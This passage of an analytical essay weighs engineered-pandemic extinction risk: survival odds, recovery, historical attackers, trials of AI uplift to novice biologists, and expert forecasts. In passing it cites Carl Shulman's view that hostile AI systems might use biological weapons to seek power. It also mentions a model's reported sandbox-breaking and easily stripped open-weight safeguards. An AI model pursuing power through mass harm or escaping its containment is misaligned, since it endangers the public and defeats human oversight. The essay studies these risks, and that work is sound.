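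The smaller population could then live on what remained for between a year and a decade. Rodriguez calls this the *grace period*, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation. People would have to learn to feed themselves before it ended. They might fail, as many lost explorers did. The men of the Franklin expedition, for example, died slowly in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But survivors of a pandemic would have tools, survival manuals and neighbours who could farm, since between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming today. Rodriguez thinks more than 50 million of them would very likely manage without any modern systems.

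Her argument that some people would survive even the worst case rests on numbers. If there are *n* separate groups and each has a probability *p* of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is *p*ⁿ, provided that their fates are independent. For 800,000 survivors, she gets results like these:

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
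| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez thinks a 99% chance of dying out is too pessimistic for a group of 10,000 survivors, and that 80% is the highest reasonable estimate for a group of 100,000. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors worldwide falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

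The independence assumption matters more after a pandemic than after most other disasters, because the disease itself could threaten every group. If it persisted in wild animals, it might keep coming back on several continents. Fear of infection could also keep small groups apart for so long that each died out. Rodriguez thinks thousands of groups are very unlikely to avoid one another for a whole generation, because they would gain so much by trading and working together. The minimum viable population she uses, 100 to 1,000 people, is at the low end of published estimates.

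On the other hand, she does not consider a pandemic that kills 99.99% of people and leaves everything else intact. Its survivors would have better prospects than those in her worst case, because the weather would be normal and buildings and farmland worldwide would be undamaged. Her conclusion that extinction is unlikely seems more reliable than any of the figures. She spent at most ten hours on each of the main questions and calls the essay a first step.

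### The materials for rebuilding

Survivors who could feed themselves might still never rebuild industry, but Ord thinks they probably would. He points out in *The precipice* that isolated peoples founded civilisations independently at least seven times, and that survivors would have a head start, with domesticated crops and animals and cities full of metal. Melting down old railings is easier than smelting iron from ore. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's similar view that nuclear war and environmental disasters are far more likely to kill billions than to cause extinction or irreversible collapse.

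The philosopher William MacAskill reaches much the same view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summarising the relevant chapter, humanity would probably recover from losing 99% of its people, though this might take centuries. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on the same question, commented on the video that he also thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely.

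The most detailed attempt to estimate the odds of rebuilding is a rough draft that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Several societies invented farming separately after the last ice age, so she expects farming to return quickly wherever the climate allows it. The industrial revolution happened only once, and nobody can work out from one example how often one would occur. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare mixture of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

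Rodriguez guesses that a farming society with nothing left over from an earlier civilisation would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise. She then estimates how much faster or slower the survivors' descendants would industrialise.

| Difference from the first time | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods and tools, but fewer natural resources | 0.5–1.5 |
| Knowledge kept in books | 1.1–2 |
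| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9–1 |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 3 and multiplying the high ones gives 90, so recovery would take roughly 100 to 3,700 years. In a more pessimistic version, which assumes that Britain's industrial revolution happened by luck, it would take 1,000 to 33,000 years. An asteroid or giant volcanic eruption is unlikely to wipe people out in that time, so she puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

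This is much less reassuring than it sounds. The multiplier for institutions and values is by far the largest, and Rodriguez calls it very speculative. Without it, the estimate of 100 to 3,700 years becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. More importantly, the calculation assumes that people will eventually industrialise if nothing kills them first. The percentages are therefore the odds of surviving natural disasters until then, and leave out the possibility that people never industrialise. By the time she published the draft, Rodriguez had come to think permanent stagnation more likely, mainly because severe global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

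Surviving books and objects could help people rebuild. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and a pandemic would leave all of them standing. Damp would ruin many books within years, but those in dry regions could last for centuries. The survivors would also have objects to copy. Early engineers needed two or three hundred years to perfect an accurate metal screw, whereas somebody rebuilding a workshop could start from an existing one.

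But having examples to copy is not always enough to rebuild a technology. Europeans lived beside Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years without matching the material, and people in the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to make seagoing canoes. Skills that depend on practice are the most vulnerable, because most pupils end up worse than their teacher and a small population has few pupils who end up better. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez says that a country whose spies stole missile designs during the Cold War could not build the missiles. However, the skills that most people need are also the most likely to survive. For example, nearly every doctor knows that germs cause disease, while very few can operate on a brain.

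Fuel is a harder problem. The first industrial societies burned coal that lay close to the surface, and later ones have used up much of it. Ord thinks that abandoned mines would make what remains easier to reach than coal was in the eighteenth century. Rodriguez points to one open-cast mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Its operators use enormous machines to clear away the overlying rock, so people with shovels could not match that. According to the summary of MacAskill's chapter, easily accessible coal is disappearing quickly, and without it a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise. These views are compatible if enough coal is accessible now but may not be in a century or two. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal.

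### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death is the obvious test of how a society copes when a disease kills a large share of its people. England's population fell from nearly 5 million to about 2.6 million, on one widely used estimate. No major kingdom collapsed. England and France extended a truce in their long war, then started fighting again in 1355. Courts kept sitting and landlords kept collecting rent. The English Parliament soon tried to stop workers from taking advantage of the labour shortage, with a 1351 law that limited wages to their level before the plague.

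After the Black Death, each survivor had more land and each employer had fewer people to hire, so wages rose. Serfdom faded in England over the next century or so, though landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened their hold on peasants. In 1363 Parliament passed a law against fine clothing for the poor, which suggests that ordinary people had begun to dress better. It soon repealed the law. Rodriguez mentions a claim that such laws disappeared because the poor had become more valuable, but this one was passed after the plague.

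Historians dispute how long the gains lasted. Rodriguez cites work by Gregory Clark, who found that wages, rents and returns on capital were back on their earlier trends within a century, while other English records show wages peaking later in the fifteenth century. Some scholars argue that expensive labour after the plague eventually encouraged the inventions of the industrial revolution. Clark's finding counts against this, and so does the fact that the plague struck much of Europe while industrialisation began only in Britain.

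Rodriguez calculates that a population growing at the fastest rate on record, about 2.2% a year, could recover from a 90% loss in about a century. At the slower rate she assumes for farming societies, it would take 240 years. At those rates, England would have replaced the people it lost to the plague in about 28 to 64 years, but it took until the seventeenth century, largely because the plague kept coming back. A disease that kept circulating could slow a modern recovery in the same way. Low birth rates could also slow it, since, as a commenter on Rodriguez's draft points out, many people today have too few children to replace themselves.

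People did not always cooperate during the Black Death, although in the same interview neither Rodriguez nor her interviewer can recall hearing of fighting then. Townspeople across the German-speaking lands murdered thousands of Jews, whom they falsely accused of poisoning wells. In Strasbourg they did this in February 1349, before the plague had arrived.

Europe's experience of the Black Death therefore shows that losing up to half the population need not destroy a society's institutions. It is much weaker evidence about a worldwide pandemic today. Some differences favour the modern world, since people now know what causes infection and few farmers can feed many people. But most medieval households grew their own food or lived near people who did, so a village could carry on after the nearest town stopped functioning. A modern city depends on an electricity grid, which survivors might have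 to restart, and on suppliers thousands of kilometres away, whom a global pandemic would disrupt too. The Black Death also killed a far smaller share of people than the pandemics that might threaten civilisation would.

### Harm that lasts after recovery

Even a full recovery might leave humanity in a worse position than before. The forum essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that writers on the subject rarely define recovery, and modestly defines it as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation can destroy itself. People who reached that point would have to survive the same dangers again, perhaps with less coal and more enemies. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or a few, but is much less sure about many.

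A pandemic that caused no collapse could also increase later dangers. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of ruining its future this century, and a pandemic raises that to 12%. The chance of a good future falls from 90% to 88%. This loss of about 2% is far too small to make the pandemic an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense, but it is as bad for the long term as a 2% chance of immediate extinction. The essay recommends measuring survivable disasters this way, as fractions of an extinction.

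A deliberate release would give people particular reasons to fight later. Countries might retaliate against a suspected culprit, or arm themselves because they expected an attack. Governments might also keep the surveillance they had introduced to catch the next attacker, and one commenter on Rodriguez's essay expects engineered pandemics to undermine liberal democracy in this way. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a fuller one if, as another commenter thinks possible, some groups regained access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone had restored the treaties, chains of command and balance of power that restrain their use.

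Some evidence suggests that the social effects of an epidemic can last for centuries. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2012 that German towns where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death also had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party in 1928. But the plague may only have revealed a hatred that those towns already had, in which case it did not cause the later violence.

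Nobody has measured how much a pandemic would change the risk of a later catastrophe, and the 2% in the example is invented. A terrible pandemic might raise the risk by starting a war, or lower it by frightening governments into controlling dangerous biology and cooperating more closely.

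## Who might release such a pathogen, and how likely the worst outcome is

Few of the people who could start a pandemic would want to, and even fewer would want it to kill everyone. The chance of the worst outcome therefore depends on how many people have both the ability to start a pandemic and the wish to kill everyone, and on how often an attempt would succeed. Researchers have some evidence about past attackers and about what AI now adds to a novice's abilities, but their estimates of the risk for the rest of the century are mostly judgement.

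### What attackers might want

An omnicidal actor wants to kill everyone, including themselves. The motive might be religious, or it might be a moral belief, such as that animals would be better off without humans or that extinction is the only sure way to end suffering. Very few people who hold such views would act on them. Most radical environmentalists, for instance, would regard human extinction as a disaster.

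Other groups might want mass death but expect some people to survive. A cult, for example, may believe that its own members will live through the end of the world. A contagious disease suits this aim badly, because it could also kill the people the cult wants to save. Terrorists with political demands have even less reason to use one, since a pandemic would strike their supporters too. Thorstad cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues that describes as a "myth" about synthetic biology the idea that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks.

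Ord suggests that a superpower or rogue state could develop a pathogen that threatens all of humanity in order to deter attacks. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons, which, unlike a pandemic, they can aim. A threat to release a disease that would also kill one's own citizens is hard to believe. A state that built such a weapon would presumably hope never to use it, but could lose control of it in an accident or a coup.

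Actors who want power need people to rule and soldiers to obey them, and a pandemic alone rarely gives anyone control. They might still release a disease if they thought they could protect their own side from it, and they might be wrong about that.

Of these attackers, only those who want to kill everyone would have a reason to go after the last isolated communities. The others might kill a large share of humanity, but extinction would defeat their purpose.

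### How cheaper technology could change who attacks

The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group in recent decades killed five people. It took place in 2001, when someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at an army laboratory. By comparison, the attacks of 11 September that year killed about 3,000 people. Judging by this record, a forecast that a small group might kill everyone looks absurd.

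One researcher who works on detecting pandemics early thinks the history of terrorism is a misleading guide to this risk. Until now, causing great harm has required a lot of knowledge, talent and money, and most people with all three want something from the world. As these requirements fall, people with other aims will gain that ability. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have no interest in a small attack, because it would cause suffering without bringing extinction closer. Such people would therefore be absent from the record, however many there were, until one of them had a real chance of succeeding.

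The expected number of attackers is the number of people able to start a pandemic that might kill everyone, multiplied by the share of them who would try. If that share is one in ten million and the number of capable people grows from 1,000 to ten million, the expected number of attackers rises from 0.0001 to 1. Ord makes the same point when he says that the pool of capable people could become thousands or millions of times larger.

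The multiplication uses a fixed *m*, but the people who gain the ability later may differ from those who have it now. People with years of scientific training have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong, so people who could skip the training might be more dangerous on average. The bigger question is whether *K* will ever be large. Most biologists today could not start such a pandemic, and the argument includes no date by which that would change.

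Another objection, from a commenter on the argument, is that many competent organisations might take risks that could bring down civilisation, but would never make the extra effort to kill the last survivors. The commenter thinks these organisations probably have far more resources than anyone who wants extinction, and therefore worries more about them than about "omnicidal maniacs". The main worry is that they would cause disasters that some people would survive.

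The commenter and the researcher disagree mainly about how hard such a release would be. The commenter says that if it takes a large institution working to an official purpose, there may be no omnicidal actors who could manage it. If a small, organised group could do it, there may be a few, and if anyone could do it on a whim, humanity has a serious problem. The commenter thinks reality is nearer the first case, because even experts underestimate how hard things are until they try them. The researcher thinks that, unless governments and companies act, one clever and dedicated person will eventually be able to do it.

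The commenter seems right about motives, which affects the three routes differently. The risk of extinction comes mainly from weak actors, so it depends heavily on how far technology spreads. Strong actors could already do enough damage to make collapse a concern, even if none of them wants a collapse.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in the 1980s, had plenty of money and several thousand members, including trained chemists and biologists. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. It had also tried to use biological weapons, but the attempts killed nobody.

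Ord calls Aum perhaps the best example of people with the motivation to destroy humanity. Thorstad says the research record makes clear that Aum had no such aim. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, concluded that Asahara had come to want to start that war. If Lifton is right, Aum was willing to see most of humanity die but expected some people to survive, so it was not strictly omnicidal.

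The same is true of a smaller group that American writers on bioterrorism often mention. In 1972 police in Chicago arrested two students who had talked of killing nearly everyone and repopulating the world with a chosen few. It is hard to name an organised group that wanted literally everyone dead and took serious steps to bring that about. That may be because such people are extremely rare, or because, as the researcher's argument implies, they have had no reason to try.

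The Soviet Union was far more capable than Aum. According to Ord, its biological weapons programme at its height employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. But the programme's aims were military, and Thorstad complains that Ord describes its size and leaves out how far it fell short of those aims.

Aum was willing to kill on a huge scale but lacked the ability, while the Soviet Union had the scientists but no wish to kill everyone. This gap between motive and ability has kept people safe so far, but these are only two cases, both more than thirty years old. Accidents at Soviet laboratories also caused fatal outbreaks of anthrax and smallpox, so a weapons programme can kill people without anyone deciding to attack.

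### Whether AI gives more people the ability

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might give people who want to release a pathogen the ability to do so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, fears that these models will supply intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes his warning but notes that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and medicine. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

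The best evidence on whether AI supplies the knowledge is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

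The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

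The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the tasks into one project and releasing the disease. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at getting useful answers from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Lack of hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it seemed to those who read the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skill nobody can learn from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), a team from the research groups SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. They report that the models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group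 as getting this step right, but only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

The team also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat the trial as evidence about current AI. This finding doesn't show that current models would help more people finish, because nobody has published a trial of that size with them. The reanalysis also covers only one of the tasks.

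Newer results on computer-based work suggest a larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices did eight sets of security-relevant biological tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review finds mixed evidence for physical laboratory work, where the gain appears to be smaller.

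AI developers test their models before release, and some have set thresholds at which they would add stronger protections. Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. The company did not judge that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, had crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety document, agrees with that decision and quotes some of the test results. In one exercise, teams worked with the model for 16 hours on stand-in problems, including one on viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the estimate for an earlier model. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which of its ideas were new or important.

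The commentary asks Anthropic to clarify what result would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic revised the threshold in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so it may not have judged models by the same standard before and after. The company that wants to sell a model is still the one judging that it has not crossed a threshold, although Anthropic publishes much of the evidence.

Smaller developers have done less testing. Reflection compared its model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write a plan with the models' help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

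*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test, done for OpenAI, of how much of a laboratory project the company's newest model could carry out alone, instead of advising a beginner. The project used harmless organisms, and because the laboratory was simulated, the test could not capture most of what goes wrong with real equipment.

Developers can limit which of a model's abilities the public can use. The widely available version of Anthropic's new model blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations have to apply for the version with looser limits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such limits can't protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the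 Age of AI* (2026) that her team found the safeguards on open-weight models cheap and easy to remove, and that these models were close to the leading ones in ability. She adds that getting information is one small step on a long path to an attack.

Most of the experts Transformer spoke to worried more about trained people than about novices, because AI could help a resentful virologist do something that a beginner couldn't do with any amount of advice. There is now a little evidence of trained people misusing AI. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported biological weapons. All five cases involved researchers outside the United States, according to Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Singapore.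 The cases don't establish that anyone meant to build a weapon. A computational biologist quoted by Zaobao points out that harmful and ordinary research often use very similar methods.

### Estimates of the probability

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chances of various disasters by 2100. The survey was informal and included only people who had chosen to attend the conference. Ord's estimate, in his 2020 book, covers any existential catastrophe, including unrecoverable collapse, so it should be higher than an estimate for extinction alone.

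The most careful attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of its 170 participants were specialists, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. They made forecasts, argued in groups and revised their answers over several rounds. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

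| Who estimated, and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Engineered pandemic causes extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Ord, 2020 | Engineered pandemic causes existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 30 (about 3%) |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% |

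The group figures are medians. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so he attributes nearly all the risk from pandemics to possible human actions.

Three of the four estimates are within a factor of about three of one another, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because they come from people who chose to work on these dangers, many of whom have read the same books. The superforecasters have better records, but those records are on questions that resolve quickly. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy on its questions about 2024 and 2030, but it could not reward accuracy about extinction. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

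In a later study, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000, a much milder event than the worst outcome. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most experts did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that a model released in April 2025 already had.

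The experts' forecasts do not show that the risk has risen fivefold, because they were guesses about what a test score would mean for the real world. The randomised trial suggests that high scores may mean less than the experts supposed. Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. Both figures were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from an existential catastrophe, and COVID-19 killed about 150 times as many.

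### Where the forecasters disagree

The tournament's specialists put the chance of extinction a hundred times higher than the superforecasters did. The specialists may think an engineered pandemic is much more likely, or that one would be much more likely to kill everyone. The economist Matt Clancy separated these two possibilities in a report for Open Philanthropy on whether faster science is worth its dangers.

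Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, assumes that the risk jumps at some date when biology becomes easier to misuse. He puts that date at 2037 or 2038, which fits the forecasts reasonably well. He also adjusts for the chance that the world changes beyond recognition first, for example because AI transforms the economy. He then works out the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, and the chance that such a pandemic causes extinction. Multiplying them gives the yearly chance of extinction:

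P(extinction) = P(pandemic) × P(extinction, given a pandemic)

Multiplying the superforecasters' two estimates gives 0.08% × 0.2%, or about 1 in 625,000 a year. The specialists' estimates give 0.58% × 3.9%, or about 1 in 4,400. The specialists' first estimate is about 7 times higher and their second about 20 times higher, so the second accounts for more of the difference.

| Yearly chance of extinction | If 0.2% of such pandemics cause extinction | If 3.9% do |
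|---|---|---|
| If the chance of a pandemic is 0.08% a year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| If the chance of a pandemic is 0.58% a year | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 4,400 |

The specialists put the chance of a pandemic about 7 times higher, and the chance that it would kill everyone if one happened about 20 times higher, so the second estimate accounts for more of the disagreement about the overall risk.

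This result depends partly on Clancy's assumptions about timing, so it is worth checking against the forecasts he started from.

| Engineered pathogen, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Kills more than 10% | 0.85% | 4% | 4.7 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

Here the pattern is even stronger. The two groups are fairly close on whether an engineered pandemic will kill more than a tenth of humanity. Given one that does, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 1% chance of extinction and the specialists' figures imply 25%. (Dividing one median by another is rough, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the next.)

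The specialists' median estimate of 25% is hard to reconcile with how many isolated places a disease would have to reach. It makes more sense if they assume that anyone able to engineer a pandemic on this scale would be trying to kill everyone, but most plausible attackers with the resources to do it would want survivors. The specialists may also know of dangers they are unwilling to describe in public. There are only 14 of them, so the median could move a lot if a few changed their minds.

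The disagreement greatly affects whether slowing science would be justified. Clancy considers a one-year pause in science, which would delay the dangerous period by a year but reduce health and income. He asks how valuable the long-term future would have to be to justify that loss. It would have to be worth roughly 100 to 500 years of the present world's wellbeing on the specialists' figures, and between 19,000 and 90,000 years on the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

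### Whether the numbers mean anything

Thorstad objects that estimates like Ord's have almost no support. He searched Ord's discussion of engineered pandemics for an argument that leads to 1 in 30, and found familiar facts about laboratory accidents, old weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology, which sceptics also accept. At the crucial point, Ord asks what will happen when groups like Aum can cause a pandemic, and Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument. He also notes that a thousand-page study of the risks of altering pathogens, done for the American government, did not mention existential risk, and that 80 million people died in the worst case it modelled.

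Thorstad also argues that people who round the chance of an unlikely event to 1 in 10,000 may think they are being cautious, but the true figure could be one in a billion. He says of Ord's estimate for natural pandemics that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe.

A commenter replied that we should consider 10,000 different pandemics instead of repeating the same one, because the worry is about natural pandemics in general, some of which might be far deadlier than COVID-19. The commenter would ask how many of them would kill more than half of the people they infected, and what would happen then. This is a fair correction, though the commenter does not claim to know the answer. There are no engineered pandemics to count yet, because much of the technology has yet to be developed.

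Thorstad also says he has had trouble getting people who worry about this to tell him exactly what the threat is. Many of them withhold the details on purpose, because a convincing account of how to kill everyone might help somebody do it. This is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to take part of the case on trust, even though the people who know the details could all be making the same mistake.

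Thorstad is right that Ord's figure is a personal judgement rather than the result of a calculation. But the lack of support for a high estimate is not evidence for a very low one. The superforecasters' 0.01% is also a judgement, and it rests on no better evidence about biology in the second half of the century. The existing evidence, on motives and on isolated survivors, suggests that extinction is much less likely than a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. This favours an estimate below Ord's, but does not settle whether the right figure is nearer one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

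## Why a pandemic alone seldom gives anyone control

A takeover requires the survivors of a pandemic to obey someone, and the disease can't make them do that. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks hostile AI systems might use biological weapons in a bid for power. Even so, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that the ability to kill most people "isn't enough to takeover everything" on its own, though it would bring a lot of influence.

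The argument that a pandemic alone seldom leads to a takeover has six premises:

1. Takeover requires lasting control, and doing damage does not provide it.
2. A contagious disease also strikes the attacker's own people, suppliers and allies.
3. It leaves weapons, command structures and many organised survivors in place.
4. It gives those survivors a reason to find the attacker and take revenge.
5. It kills workers on whom the attacker depends, or frightens them into staying at home.
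6. The disorder afterwards benefits whoever is best organised, who may not be the attacker.

These obstacles are mostly separate, so the argument doesn't fail if one premise is false. A cult that had protected its members from the disease would still have to deal with every surviving army. But a large state that had protected its whole population could avoid several obstacles at once, because it would keep its workers, soldiers and officials. The argument is therefore much weaker for large states than for small groups.

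### Damage and control

The research organisation Forethought points out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and a broad workforce to produce things. Killing people does not win the loyalty of any of these groups.

A pandemic bad enough to bring down governments would also wreck much of what a new ruler needs to govern. The leaders of a successful coup, by contrast, inherit a working state, in which tax offices stay open and most officers keep following orders. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. But even a successful coup captures only one of nearly 200 countries.

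As an opposite case, Patel pointed out to Shulman that the Taliban beat the United States with decades-old rifles. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position but could not easily suppress local violence while observing legal and ethical limits. Someone who had killed billions of people would presumably ignore those limits. But they would still have to watch and coerce the survivors year after year, which would take many loyal people unless machines could do the watching.

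### What the United States concluded in 1969

In 1969, President Richard Nixon's administration reviewed the United States' large biological weapons programme. That October, staff at the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the findings for senior officials. They described the weapons as inexpensive but relatively unreliable and uncontrollable, because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area. They concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", were too slow to be much use for retaliation, and would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war.

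The staff also thought that somebody might secretly use biological weapons to kill a large part of the American population, but they did not consider it a tenable threat that an enemy would secretly use them to achieve strategic military objectives.

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, delivered on 25 November, Nixon (1969) said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, renounced every biological method of warfare, including weapons meant only to incapacitate, and confined the programme to defensive research. The United States renounced only the first use of chemical weapons, and kept a stockpile to deter other countries and to retaliate. Officials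 acting only out of revulsion would probably have given up nerve gas too.

This is good evidence that a state with other powerful weapons saw little to gain from disease. Most of the agents in the American stockpile did not spread from person to person, and a contagious disease would be harder still to control. But the council's staff also gave a lot of weight to political drawbacks, and the decision was a response to growing criticism at home and abroad. A country without nuclear weapons might have judged differently. The Soviet Union, which did have them, signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. The American officials were also thinking about wars between states, so they did not ask whether somebody could use a pandemic to rule the world.

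They thought incapacitating weapons might be an exception. These might give a country a military advantage if it used them first against an unprepared enemy that could not respond in kind or escalate.

### An attacker with protection

An attacker with a vaccine or other reliable protection that its rivals lacked would not have to fear infecting its own side. How much this differential protection helps depends on how many people it covers.

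A small group could perhaps protect itself in secret, but it would then be outnumbered by angry survivors. A state that protected 100 million people would be far stronger, but it would find it hard to hide the protection from its own doctors, foreign scientists and other countries' spies. Rivals who found out would know that protection was possible and might copy it.

The attacker would also have to rely on the protection for its own survival. Nobody could test that protection against a real pandemic beforehand, and diseases change as they spread. Even if it worked perfectly at home, the people abroad who supply the attacker's imported fuel, medicines and machine parts would be dying.

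In a 2025 biosecurity report, Stanford University's Hoover Institution warned that a weapon that could harm some people and spare others would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for giving up biological weapons. The possibility long seemed hypothetical, but the institution called for careful reconsideration because biotechnology has advanced. This concern is a reason to keep watching the field, but it doesn't show that anyone could rely on such a weapon in a worldwide outbreak, where a mistake could kill the attacker's own population.

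A state might also gain an advantage without any secret protection, because it was better than its rivals at closing borders and treating the sick. But it could not be sure in advance that it would do better. Before COVID-19, many experts rated the United States and Britain among the best-prepared countries, and both then had high death tolls.

### An attacker nobody can identify

Fear of revenge deters attackers only if they expect to be identified, and they might not. In 1969, the National Security Council's staff thought the United States was unlikely to detect a secret biological attack or identify who was behind it. The FBI took almost seven years to name a culprit for the anthrax letters of 2001, even though there was plenty of evidence from the envelopes. The Hoover Institution warns that governments could arm proxies with biological weapons to terrorise a rival without being directly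 linked to the attack.

Staying hidden makes it harder for attackers to take power. A group that wanted to rule would eventually have to give orders, and people would ask why it had come through the pandemic so well. This is less of a problem for an established state, which already has a government and an army and could extend its influence without admitting that it released the pathogen.

Survivors might also act without proof. The Hoover Institution describes a scenario in which faked evidence of a biological attack is used to justify sanctions or military action against the supposed culprit. If people can retaliate over a faked attack, they can also retaliate against the wrong country after a real one. That might save the attacker from punishment, but it could start a nuclear war that harmed the attacker along with everyone else.

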